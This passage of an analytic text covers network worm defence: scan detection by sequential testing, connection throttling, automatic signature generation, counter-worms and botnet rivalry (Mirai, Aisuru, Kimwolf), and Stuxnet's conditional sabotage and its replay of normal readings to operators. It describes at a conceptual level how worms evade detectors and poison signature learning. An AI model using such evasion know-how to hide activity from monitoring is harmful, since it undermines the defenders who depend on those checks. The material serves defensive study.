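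These limits assume that everyone takes part. Moore and colleagues also simulated partial deployment, using a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001. With a two-hour reaction time, Code Red still infected over 25% of its potential victims when three-quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because these providers also carry traffic between other networks.

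Faster worms spread through even small gaps in filtering. At 100 probes a second, the worm infected 18% of the machines in a day even though the 100 best-connected providers filtered almost instantly. The paper attributes this to the 0.3% of paths without a filter, but that figure counts paths between networks. Between individual vulnerable machines, 1.1% of paths had no filter. Over 24 hours, one infected machine would become about 8 if 0.3% of its probes got through, and about 1,800 if 1.1% did.

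Even with filters at every network's border, 0.7% of paths stayed open, presumably those between machines on the same network, so adding more providers would not have closed them all. Stopping a worm from spreading within a network requires a defence inside it.

### Limiting new connections

Williamson, at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, proposed such a defence in *Throttling Viruses*. An uninfected computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while a worm contacts as many new ones as it can. A program on each computer can therefore slow connections to new machines without much effect on the computer's user.

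Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program that keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through at once. Other connection requests wait in a queue, from which the program releases one address each second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections.

A test worm that tried 20 addresses a second filled the throttle's queue in 5.4 seconds, and five of its requests got out. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, after a quarter of a second, and one request got out. The fastest results are odd because a queue of 100 should take half a second to fill at 200 requests a second, but the reported time is 0.02 seconds. Perhaps the test worm sent its first requests in a burst.

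The throttle protects other computers from the one it runs on, but that computer can still be infected. Without the throttle, Nimda infected all 16 machines on a test network in just over 20 minutes. With the throttle on 75% of the machines, Nimda infected about half of them in that time, and with it on all of them, the worm could not spread. A company benefits from installing the throttle on all its machines, but a single user gains nothing from installing it.

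An attacker can avoid filling the queue by making the worm try less than one new address a second. This greatly slows a worm that scans at random. At one address a second, a machine infected with Code Red would have needed over three hours to find a victim, instead of about 20 minutes. But a worm with an accurate hit list could still infect a machine every second.

Twycross and Williamson received no complaints from the colleagues who tried the throttle, but an outside test was less favourable. In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) ran it on two recordings of traffic from a medium-sized internet provider. The throttle blocked only 5 of the 12 infected machines, and let one slow scanner make 526 new contacts before stopping it. It also noticeably delayed 84 harmless machines out of 404 in one recording and 59 out of 451 in the other. Web pages that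 load images from many servers can cause such delays.

### Counting failed connections

Scanners differ from ordinary users in speed and in how often their connections fail. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, only 4.4% of the addresses had an active machine, so connections to random addresses would nearly always fail.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, turned this into a test called Threshold Random Walk. It looks only at the first time an outside computer contacts each local address, and at whether the connection succeeds. Suppose that a harmless computer succeeds with probability *θ*₀ = 0.8 and a scanner with probability *θ*₁ = 0.2. The test keeps a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the scanner hypothesis explains the outcomes so far:

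- The ratio starts at 1.
- A failure multiplies it by (1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀) = 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- A success multiplies it by *θ*₁/*θ*₀ = 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, *α*, and a desired detection rate, *β*. The test classifies the computer as a scanner when the ratio reaches *β*/*α*, and as harmless when it falls to (1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*). With *α* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.99, these thresholds are 99 and about 0.01.

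Four failed attempts in a row raise the ratio to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, so the test identifies a scanner on the fourth. If the second attempt succeeds by luck, the ratio goes 4, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the test needs six attempts. The test has no time window, so scanning slowly doesn't help the attacker.

Jung and colleagues compared the test with two widely used intrusion detection systems, Bro and Snort, on a day of the laboratory's traffic:

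| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, out of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Average number of addresses a known scanner reached first | 4.0 | 21.4 | 16.8 |
| Suspected scanners flagged, out of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Harmless computers flagged, out of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |

Bro's perfect score on known scanners means little, because Bro itself had flagged them as scanners. The new test's high score on suspected scanners is also weak evidence. Jung and colleagues classified a computer as suspected if it had failed to connect to at least 80% of the addresses it tried, which is almost what the test measures, and they admit that the argument is nearly circular. The new test's gain in speed is more convincing, because Bro had identified the 121 scanners by a different rule.

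Most false alarms came from web crawlers and from proxies, which pass on requests for many users. Failed connections are also less informative on networks where computers often join and leave. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) later examined this problem in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*.

The laboratory already used Bro to block scanners automatically. Its staff reported that when the blocking failed, attackers usually broke into a machine within hours rather than days or weeks. The new test flagged nearly 14,000 computers in a day, but the laboratory's equipment couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day.

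### Catching infected machines from inside

A worm detector also has to watch a network's own computers, and a computer may have made hundreds of successful connections before a worm infects it. In the original test, these successes would offset the worm's failed connections and delay detection. Schechter and colleagues solved this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. With their settings, each failure triples the ratio, each success divides it by seven, and the alarm threshold is 19,800. Starting from 1, nine failures in a row raise the ratio to 19,683, just short of the threshold, so the tenth triggers the alarm.

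The detector waits three seconds before it counts an unanswered request as a failure, and a fast worm can send thousands of requests in that time. Schechter and colleagues therefore added a limit based on credits. Each computer starts with ten, loses one for every new contact and gains two if the contact succeeds. A worm whose contacts mostly fail soon runs out, but a busy web browser gains credits as fast as it uses them. A computer with more than ten credits loses up to a third of them each second until it has ten, so a worm can't use credits built up during earlier browsing.

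On the same two recordings, this system found 11 of the 12 infected machines, and the credit limit slowed only computers that the test also flagged. Of its 34 alarms, six were false and 17 came from file-sharing programs, which also contact many machines that don't answer. In *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (2008), Jung, Milito and Paxson later applied a sequential test that can also use the rate of new connections as evidence.

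A worm can evade a test based on failed connections by mixing in successful ones. If it also contacts a machine that is sure to answer each time it tries a new address, each pair of contacts multiplies the ratio by 3/7, and the alarm never goes off. Defenders can run a separate test for each type of service, so that successful web connections don't hide failed attempts on a database. They can also test local and outside contacts separately. Neither measure helps against a worm like NotPetya, which logs in to machines whose addresses it already has.

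An attacker can also trigger false alarms on purpose. A web page full of images at dead addresses would make every visitor's computer look like a scanner. Schechter and colleagues suggest letting a blocked user solve a puzzle to prove that a person is browsing. An attacker can also get an innocent computer blocked by forging its address as the source of failed requests. The Berkeley laboratory therefore kept a list of important outside machines that its system must never block. The defender can also answer some requests with a decoy machine and check whether the sender completes the connection, which is hard to do from a forged address.

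### Signatures without human authors

Content filtering allows more time than address blocking, but it requires a signature. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) reports that experts took hours or even days to produce one. The paper's system, EarlyBird, examines all traffic on a link and counts how often each string of bytes occurs and how many different senders and receivers it passes between. A string that many computers send to many others is probably part of a worm, so EarlyBird passes it to a filter as a signature.

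EarlyBird ran for eight months on part of the University of California's San Diego campus network, handling 200 megabits a second. It produced signatures for every worm known to be active there, and for Blaster, MyDoom and Kibuv.B it did so hours or days before anyone published one. Singh and colleagues report relatively few false alarms, mostly from spam and a Windows networking protocol, which they could exempt. This is good evidence that EarlyBird was faster than people, but the trial included no new worm as fast as Slammer.

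Kim and Karp (2004) developed Autograph at the same time. It looks for repeated content only in suspicious traffic. It first flags outside computers that have failed to connect to more than a set number of local addresses, then collects everything they send over successful connections in the next 24 hours. This reduces the amount of harmless traffic it could mistake for a worm. But Autograph can't detect worms like Slammer that never open a connection, and the suggested interval between its searches for signatures is about ten minutes, long enough for Slammer to finish spreading.

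Autograph's operators can get signatures sooner by requiring fewer examples of suspicious traffic, but a harmless string is then more likely to look common. Kim and Karp therefore let monitors on different networks share information about scanners, so that each monitor can identify suspicious traffic earlier.

A worm's author can respond by changing the code in every copy. Inserting one byte would defeat a program that cuts traffic into fixed-length pieces, because every later piece would shift. Autograph instead ends a piece wherever a certain pattern occurs in the content, so the pieces after an insertion stay the same. If the worm encrypts most of its code differently each time, only short strings are common to all copies, such as the address an exploit writes over a program's jump address. Kim and Karp consider four bytes too short for a safe signature, because even in random data at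 200 megabits a second, a given four-byte string would turn up about every three minutes.

Later systems therefore required several short strings to occur together. Attackers can poison the traffic from which these systems learn. For example, an attacker could scan a few addresses to get flagged and then send ordinary-looking requests, so that the system produces a signature that blocks real users. Defenders can test each signature against a record of normal traffic before using it, but an attacker could have put the worm's fixed strings into harmless traffic weeks earlier, so that the test rejects the correct signature.

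### Alerts that a computer can check

Networks could respond faster if they shared alarms, but a false alarm would then spread as fast as a true one. Manuel Costa and colleagues addressed this problem in 2005 with a system called Vigilante. Some computers run their programs in a slow mode, under a monitor that tracks data arriving from the network. If a program is about to execute such data or jump to an address taken from it, the monitor stops the program and sends out an alert containing the messages that caused the attempt.

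A computer that receives the alert replays the messages against an isolated copy of its own software. If the attack works there, the alert is genuine and the computer generates a filter; otherwise, it ignores the alert. Because of this check, the computer never has to trust the sender. In tests with Slammer, Blaster and Code Red, producing an alert took at most a few seconds and checking it took a fraction of a second, which is fast enough to respond even to Slammer.

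A verified alert can't be a false alarm about the vulnerability, but a filter that is too broad could still block some legitimate traffic. The method also works only against worms that exploit a software flaw. A worm that logs in with a stolen password or publishes a package with a stolen token doesn't hijack any program, so there would be nothing to replay.

### When the defence does the damage

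On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for automatically detecting and blocking attacks. The file made Falcon read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. The fault was accidental. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute, compared with just over 2,000 infections a minute at Code Red's peak.

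Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had crashed. Many crashed again whenever they started, before they could download a correction, so someone had to delete the file by hand. A throttle that wrongly slows a connection delays the user by a few seconds, and an operator can lift a wrongly placed block. Falcon's error did much more harm because Falcon ran deep inside Windows, where an error could stop the whole machine.

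CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but files describing new attack methods went to everyone at once. The company has since said it releases these files in stages too. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have failed. The other 99% would have waited 78 minutes longer for protection, which is acceptable against a worm like Code Red but not against one like Slammer. A much shorter wait would have caught this fault, because the machines crashed soon after receiving the file, but errors that take days to appear are harder to catch this way.

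Most claims about automatic defences in 2025 and 2026 come from companies that sell them. The 64 minutes npm took to react to ChainDrop are better evidence, because outsiders can check the public release record to see when an infected version appeared and disappeared. On npm, GitHub uses content filtering (its upload block) and delayed release (Dependabot's three-day wait), but a person still confirms each new detection.

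## Malware that attacks other malware

Some malware removes other malware from the computers it breaks into. A **counter-worm** is meant to help the computer's owner. It spreads by itself to remove another worm or close the flaw that worm used. Criminal malware removes other malware because its operator doesn't want to share the machine.

The earliest known example ran on the ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved from one mainframe to another. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and then wrote Reaper, a program that found Creeper and deleted it. Reaper is a precedent for the technique, but we can learn little from it about using the technique on strangers' computers, because Creeper was a harmless test.

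### Welchia

Blaster began to spread on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later someone released Welchia, also known as Nachi. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, installed it and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Before attacking an address, Welchia sent a small packet called a ping to check whether a machine was there. This let it skip empty addresses, but infected machines sent so many pings that they clogged the networks around them. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, among others. Patching a machine didn't protect it from the congestion, because a few unpatched machines on the same network could send enough pings to slow everyone down.

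Welchia also came too late to prevent most infections. At the nine-minute doubling time usually quoted for Blaster, one infection could grow to a million in about three hours. Welchia could still stop reinfection and close the flaw to later worms.

### Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot

Later counter-worms went after home routers, cameras and video recorders, which often still had their factory passwords and whose owners rarely updated them.

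Wifatch, which the security company Symantec described in 2015, removed other malware from tens of thousands of devices and left a message telling owners to change their passwords. Its anonymous authors published most of the code and said they had written it partly to learn and partly to improve security. Nobody has found them using Wifatch for an attack, but it also gave them a backdoor into the devices, and owners had to trust what they said about how they would use it.

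Hajime appeared in October 2016 and blocked the network ports that rival malware used to enter devices. It displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Researchers found no attack code in it, but its author could send new code to all the infected devices, which numbered 300,000 by some estimates. Like a criminal botnet, Hajime kept other malware out without repairing the device. It disappeared when the device restarted and left the factory password unchanged.

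BrickerBot (2017) instead overwrote the device's storage, often leaving the owner with a useless device. A person calling himself Janit0r claimed to have written it to get insecure devices off the internet before criminals could use them, a clearer stated aim than Hajime's. He also claimed over ten million victims, but nobody has verified that number.

### Criminals evicting criminals

In early 2004 the e-mail worm Netsky removed two other worms, Mydoom and Bagle, from the computers it infected, but remained on those computers itself. The programmers behind Netsky and Bagle released one version after another, with insults to each other in the code. Sven Jaschan, the German student who confessed to writing Netsky, said he had started it to fight the other two worms.

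In 2010, the developer of SpyEye, a kit for stealing bank passwords, added an option to delete its older competitor, Zeus. His motive was money. Later that year, Zeus's developer reportedly gave him the Zeus code, which did more to settle the contest than the delete option.

### Mirai

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying common factory passwords, and used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked it for seven months with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. They could recognise its scans because Mirai put the destination address in a field that normally holds a random number.

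On 1 August 2016 a single computer at a hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. Some 40 minutes after it stopped, the botnet appeared. Within the first minute 834 devices were scanning, and the botnet had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours.

The paper gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but this doesn't describe the early growth well. The number is probably an average over the first 20 hours, since growing from one device to 64,500 in that time takes about 16 doublings, or one every 75 minutes. The actual counts imply that the botnet doubled every two or three minutes between the first and tenth minutes, and then about every eight hours. Most likely, the first scan had produced a list of vulnerable devices, and the attacker infected these before the botnet had to find more.

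Most devices infected with Mirai scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, about a six-thousandth of Slammer's rate. The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016, reached 600,000 in late November after a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. At one Colombian internet provider, the number fell by 98.5%, which suggests that some providers took action.

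Mirai killed rival malware on each device it infected, including other versions of Mirai, and closed the ports it had used to get in. Like Hajime, it was erased by a restart, after which either Mirai or a rival could infect the device again.

The contest grew after Mirai's author published the source code on 30 September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common. The original botnet gave way to two newer ones in mid-October. Changing the code didn't guarantee success. One group kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th by lookups of its servers' names, while the top-ranked group showed no such changes. These rankings use data from one American internet provider, so they are only a rough guide to size.

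### Aisuru and Kimwolf

QiAnXin XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025) describes a similar fight in 2025 between two botnets, Aisuru and Rapper Bot, over one type of video recorder. Many botnets recognise rivals by habits such as deleting their own program file after starting, so Aisuru's developers made it keep its file, name the file after an ordinary software library and run under the name of a common system program. XLab estimated Aisuru's size at about 300,000 devices. Part of XLab's account comes from an anonymous source, but XLab could see the disguises in the code.

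American authorities dismantled Rapper Bot in August 2025. According to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*, the number of devices contacting Aisuru's control servers each day then rose from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 within days. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Aisuru took over devices that Rapper Bot had lost. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that infected devices sent so much traffic during Aisuru's attacks that American internet providers' other customers got slower service.

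In October 2025 Aisuru's operators used the botnet to start Kimwolf, which spread in a new way, through rented access to residential proxies. These services pass a customer's traffic through someone's home connection. Many also let the customer reach other devices in the home, including TV boxes with an open debugging port, so the router's firewall didn't protect them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) reports that Kimwolf reached 800,000 devices by mid-October and later more than two million.

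The security company Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but Krebs on Security (2026) found that several new botnets had copied the method and were competing for the same devices. Botnets also commonly reuse older code. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet from August 2026 that still uses Mirai's framework.

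Infecting a device in the factory is the surest way to reach it before rivals do. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google concluded the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had done this to more than 1.3 million TV boxes.

### A model of two worms

The logistic model for a single worm extends easily to a worm and a counter-worm. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm and *b* the share that have the counter-worm, with growth rates *K* and *L*. The counter-worm can take over any machine it doesn't already have, and it patches each one, so the worm can't return:

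- d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a* − *b*) − *Lab*
- d*b*/d*t* = *Lb*(1 − *b*)

The second equation is the ordinary logistic equation and doesn't contain *a*, so the worm can't slow the counter-worm. The counter-worm always wins eventually, and the important question is how much happens before then.

If a worm starts from one of 360,000 vulnerable machines and spreads with *K* = 1.8 per hour, the July 2001 fit for Code Red, it has about 221 machines after three hours, less than 0.1% of the population. A counter-worm that starts from one machine at that point and spreads at the same rate would still let the worm reach a peak of 87% of all vulnerable machines.

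| Counter-worm's delay | Its growth rate | Infected by the worm at the peak | Infected by the worm at some point | Average time infected, over all vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 17% | 31% | 23 minutes |
| 1 hour | Same | 45% | 68% | 65 minutes |
| 3 hours | Same | 87% | 98% | 3 hours |
| 3 hours | Double | 12% | 19% | 10 minutes |

When the rates are equal, the result depends almost entirely on *c*, the number of machines the worm has when the counter-worm has one. The peak share infected is (√(1 + *c*) − 1)/(√(1 + *c*) + 1), and the share infected at some point is 1 − ln(1 + *c*)/*c*. The average time infected is ln(1 + *c*)/*K*, which is almost exactly the delay when the delay is long. A late counter-worm of equal speed therefore prevents very few infections but limits how long they last. This helps against a worm that sends spam, but hardly at all against one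 that wipes disks on arrival.

The first two rows are rough, because chance can shift each worm's early growth by 40 minutes or more.

Doubling the growth rate works much better than any realistic cut in the delay, but a random-scanning counter-worm must scan twice as fast to grow twice as fast. At this *K*, each machine with the worm makes about six useful probes a second, so a fully infected population makes about 2.1 million a second. A counter-worm of equal speed keeps traffic at that level after the worm has gone, and the faster one doubles it. The model leaves out congestion, which is what made Welchia harmful, so its result for the faster counter-worm is the least reliable in the table.

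A counter-worm could avoid scanning. In 2001 a programmer published the code for CRclean, which was designed to wait for a machine infected with Code Red II to attack it and then counter-attack that machine. The programmer is not known to have released it onto the internet. In the model, such a passive counter-worm grows at the rate *Kab*. Early in the outbreak, few infected machines attack it, so it grows slowly. Once the worm has infected nearly every machine, *a* is close to 1 − *b*, and the passive counter-worm spreads as fast as a scanning one with the same growth rate as the worm.

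Published models include more of what people do. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) and *On the Performance Evaluation of Encounter-based Worm Interactions Based on Node Characteristics* (2007) call the counter-worm a predator and the worm its prey. As in the equations above, the predator takes over both clean and infected machines. *Encounter-based worms* also includes people who patch or clean machines by hand, and machines that become vulnerable again, for example when a restart removes a worm that lived only in memory. Both papers study worms that spread when two devices meet, so their results don't apply directly to worms that scan at random.

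Rival criminal malware needs a different equation if each program blocks further infections on the machines it holds and neither can remove the other. Both can then grow only by infecting clean machines. If they grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and a three-hour head start leaves the latecomer with about 1,600 of the 360,000 machines. The latecomer's operators therefore have a strong reason to find a way to remove the leader's malware, and the leader's operators have a reason to disguise it, as Aisuru's did.

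### Cleaning computers without the owner's consent

The best argument for benign worms is that owners often don't act. Many left their machines unpatched for weeks after Code Red, and the owner of an infected camera may never learn that it is attacking someone. Most victims of a DDoS attack could not have prevented it, so letting owners decide whether to secure their devices protects the owners when it should protect the victims.

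Counter-worms face serious objections. The author can't test one on every kind of machine it will reach, and a restart that is a nuisance on a desktop could be dangerous on a hospital device. A mistake spreads as fast as the repair, and the author may have no way to recall it. Administrators who see an unknown program break in have to treat it as an attack, so a counter-worm creates work for them even when it runs as intended. Good intentions don't protect the author legally either. In Morris's case, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to cause damage.

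Court-authorised clean-ups deal with some of these objections. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete web shells, programs that let an attacker issue commands remotely, from hundreds of American mail servers. It didn't patch the servers or look for other malware, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards. In August 2023 it took over the Qakbot botnet's servers and made the infected computers download an uninstaller. In January 2025 it announced that it had removed PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,250 American computers by triggering the malware's built-in self-delete command.

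These operations didn't spread by themselves, and each targeted one known program through access that the attackers had already created. This made them much safer than Welchia but also much slower. The 2021 clean-up came six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws in its mail software. Slammer spread too quickly for anyone to have obtained a judge's approval in time to stop it.

Many operations against botnets leave the infected machines unchanged. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the March 2026 seizure of servers and domains used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected over three million devices. It doesn't mention any repair of the devices, and another botnet can infect a device whose flaw hasn't been fixed.

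Sality, a botnet of about 15,000 machines, had no central server to seize. Its machines kept lists of other infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they were online. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026) explains how the security company CrowdStrike used these checks to replace the entries with machines it controlled. This cut off the operator. A non-profit group then worked with internet providers to notify the infected machines' owners.

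DARPA wanted to go further with a programme called Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS). In the solicitation (SAM Daily, 2017), DARPA asked for ways to identify infected networks and automatically produce exploits for large numbers of known flaws, and for autonomous agents that would enter through those flaws and neutralise the malware. Keromytis (2017) describes the goal as "Internet-scale" operations to deny adversaries the use of neutral parties' systems.

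The agents would act without the owners' permission because DARPA considered responding to each incident too slow and expensive, according to Defense One's *DARPA looks for tech to wipe out botnets, cyberattacks* (2017). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA hires two trusted computing companies to devise cyber security* (2018) reports two contracts worth nearly $14 million in total and says the programme was meant to maintain privacy and other legal safeguards. Defense One (2018) reports a third contract, worth $1.2 million, to locate botnets.

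Like Welchia, HACCS enters devices through a security flaw, a method the FBI's clean-ups mostly avoided. The main difference from Welchia is that DARPA planned to measure the risks first. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* lists measures that include how accurately an agent identifies infected networks and device types, and how stable its means of entry is. The accuracy must be very high, because an agent that disabled one device in a thousand would break 3,000 of the three million devices in the four botnets of March 2026. A warrant from an American court also wouldn't settle whether the agent may enter the many devices in other countries.

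### Fixed rules and human strategy

These contests involve hardly any strategy on the infected machine. Welchia looked for Blaster's file and deleted it. Mirai's process-killer tried nothing new, whether or not it recognised a rival. The two-worm model fits such programs because its growth rates never change in response to the opponent.

The people behind the malware do respond to each other. Aisuru's disguises make sense only as a response to the methods rivals used to find it. Mirai's operators also attacked one another's infrastructure. Of the 484 control-server addresses that Antonakakis and colleagues identified, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks. When the network company Lumen blocked Kimwolf's control servers, Kimwolf's operators had new ones running within hours, according to Clubic. Software carried out each move in seconds or less, but a person still had to choose the next one, and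 that took hours to weeks.

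## Stuxnet as malware that acted without commands

Unlike Kimwolf's operators, the developers of Stuxnet couldn't rely on control servers. Their target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the computers that ran the machinery had no internet connection. Nobody outside could signal a copy in the plant to act, so the developers had to write the conditions for acting into the program.

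The Natanz plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, whose rotors spin uranium hexafluoride gas at about 1,000 revolutions a second to separate its lighter and heavier forms. The plant grouped its centrifuges into cascades of 164. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the motors and valves. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, and Stuxnet reached the controllers through those computers.

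### Conditions in place of commands

Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reconstructs the attack from the program's code. In outline, Stuxnet took these steps:

1. It spread to other Windows computers on the same local network and to USB sticks, looking for a computer that programmed Siemens controllers.
2. It checked that the controller was the right model and was connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer. If not, it left the controller alone.
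3. If the equipment matched, it put its own code on the controller and monitored the motors for about 13 days, expecting them to run at 807 to 1,210 revolutions a second.
4. It ordered the motors to speed up to 1,410 revolutions a second, and returned them to normal after 15 minutes.
5. About 27 days later, it slowed the motors almost to a stop and sped them up again, which took 50 minutes. The two attacks then alternated, about 27 days apart.

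Stuxnet timed its attacks by counting speed readings, so the count probably paused whenever the centrifuges stood still. The wait before the first attack was shorter because the counter started just over halfway to the number that triggered an attack.

An older version instead closed valves so that gas flowed into the centrifuges but couldn't leave, raising the pressure. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and in development two years earlier. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it attacked six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, for unclear reasons. Six may be the number that one controller managed. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who also analyzed the code, says that one controller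 could run the valves of up to six cascades.

### What the control room showed

The valve attack recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop to the operators' screens and to the plant's own control program. Most accounts say the speed attack did this too. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his analysis, the speed attack suspended the controller's normal program. That program could no longer update the stored speeds, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal values.

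Symantec says Stuxnet did record the normal speeds and play them back to the monitoring software. The two accounts may describe different parts of the attack, since Symantec found the playback in the Windows component and Langner describes the controller. Either way, the operators would have seen normal speeds. Langner thinks people in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again, unless they were wearing ear protection.

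Stuxnet's attacks lasted up to 50 minutes and came once a month, so people would have had plenty of time to intervene if they had known about them. Stuxnet prevented a reaction by hiding what it was doing.

### Broken centrifuges

The usual estimate of the damage comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary report by the same Washington think tank. It draws on reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the IAEA said up to 10% could fail in a normal year, or about 200 in three months, so something unusual probably happened.

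The code is good evidence that the centrifuges were the target. After slowing the motors, Stuxnet returns them to 1,064 revolutions a second. In 2008 a government official had told the institute that this was the standard speed of Iran's centrifuges. At 1,410 revolutions a second, the rotor would be close to flying apart.

The evidence that Stuxnet broke the 1,000 centrifuges is weaker. Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz used either make of frequency converter. Poor manufacturing is another possible cause, though it wouldn't explain why the centrifuges took so long to fail. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, although it stayed well below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. The speed attack may also have ended before the rotors reached full speed. After 15 minutes at the programmed acceleration, they would have been spinning at between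 1,324 and 1,381 revolutions a second, and vibration might still have broken them.

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected. He infers from the code that the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so even destroying every running machine would not have ended the programme. Langner's estimate that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years is harder to check.

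The code reveals much less about who wrote it. It contains a number that could be a date, 9 May 1979, when Iran's new government executed Habib Elghanian, a member of the country's Jewish community. But Symantec warns that the number may mean nothing, and that attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else. The attribution to the United States and Israel relies mainly on what unnamed officials told David Sanger of the New York Times for a June 2012 article. Morton's history of the case also points to similarities between Stuxnet and two other programs, Duqu and Flame, which suggest a common origin but don't identify it.

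### How Stuxnet got out

Infected computers with internet access reported to two control servers. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010, and by 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 60% of them in Iran. Each computer sent its name, so Symantec could count computers rather than IP addresses. The computers shared just over 40,000 public addresses, so counting addresses, as a network telescope does, would have missed more than half of them. Symantec's count is too low because it leaves out computers that couldn't reach the servers. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the traffic.

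The developers had tried to limit Stuxnet's spread. It never attacked random internet addresses, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and no copy would infect a computer after 24 June 2012. The 2007 version spread only through project files for Siemens controllers, but later versions had several more methods and used four zero-days. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who could carry the program into the plant.

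The officials Sanger cited gave a different explanation for the outbreak, saying that an error in a new version let Stuxnet spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz. Stuxnet then spread beyond the plant, they said, when the engineer later connected the computer to the internet. Langner objects that an infected controller held only the sabotage code, without the part that infects computers, so the engineer's computer couldn't have caught Stuxnet from a controller. This rules out one route, but the engineer's computer could have caught it from another Windows computer in the plant.

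The infection records are better evidence. Every copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through, with the time of each infection. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that the company had too few samples to use these lists in September 2010. By February 2011 it had 3,280 samples and could trace 12,000 infections back to ten first infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers struck in three waves, in June–July 2009, March 2010 and April–May 2010. The March version, which they released at only one organisation, accounts for 69% of the traced infections.

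According to these records, Stuxnet was already outside Natanz when it began to spread, so an escape from the plant isn't needed to explain the outbreak. Langner thinks the attackers infected contractors who worked at Natanz, who then carried Stuxnet to their other clients on laptops and USB sticks. From there, it could travel abroad over the private connections between companies' local networks. Symantec also attributes the spread to cooperation between organisations, because the 12,000 infections involved 1,800 different network names.

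The traced infections are only about an eighth of the total, and Symantec recovered few samples from 2009. Symantec also didn't name the five organisations, so its report alone doesn't establish that they supplied Natanz. Langner (2011) had no access to the data but found the analysis plausible. A copy may also have left the plant on an engineer's laptop, but that copy would have added to an outbreak that had already begun elsewhere.

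### Limits on spread and limits on effect

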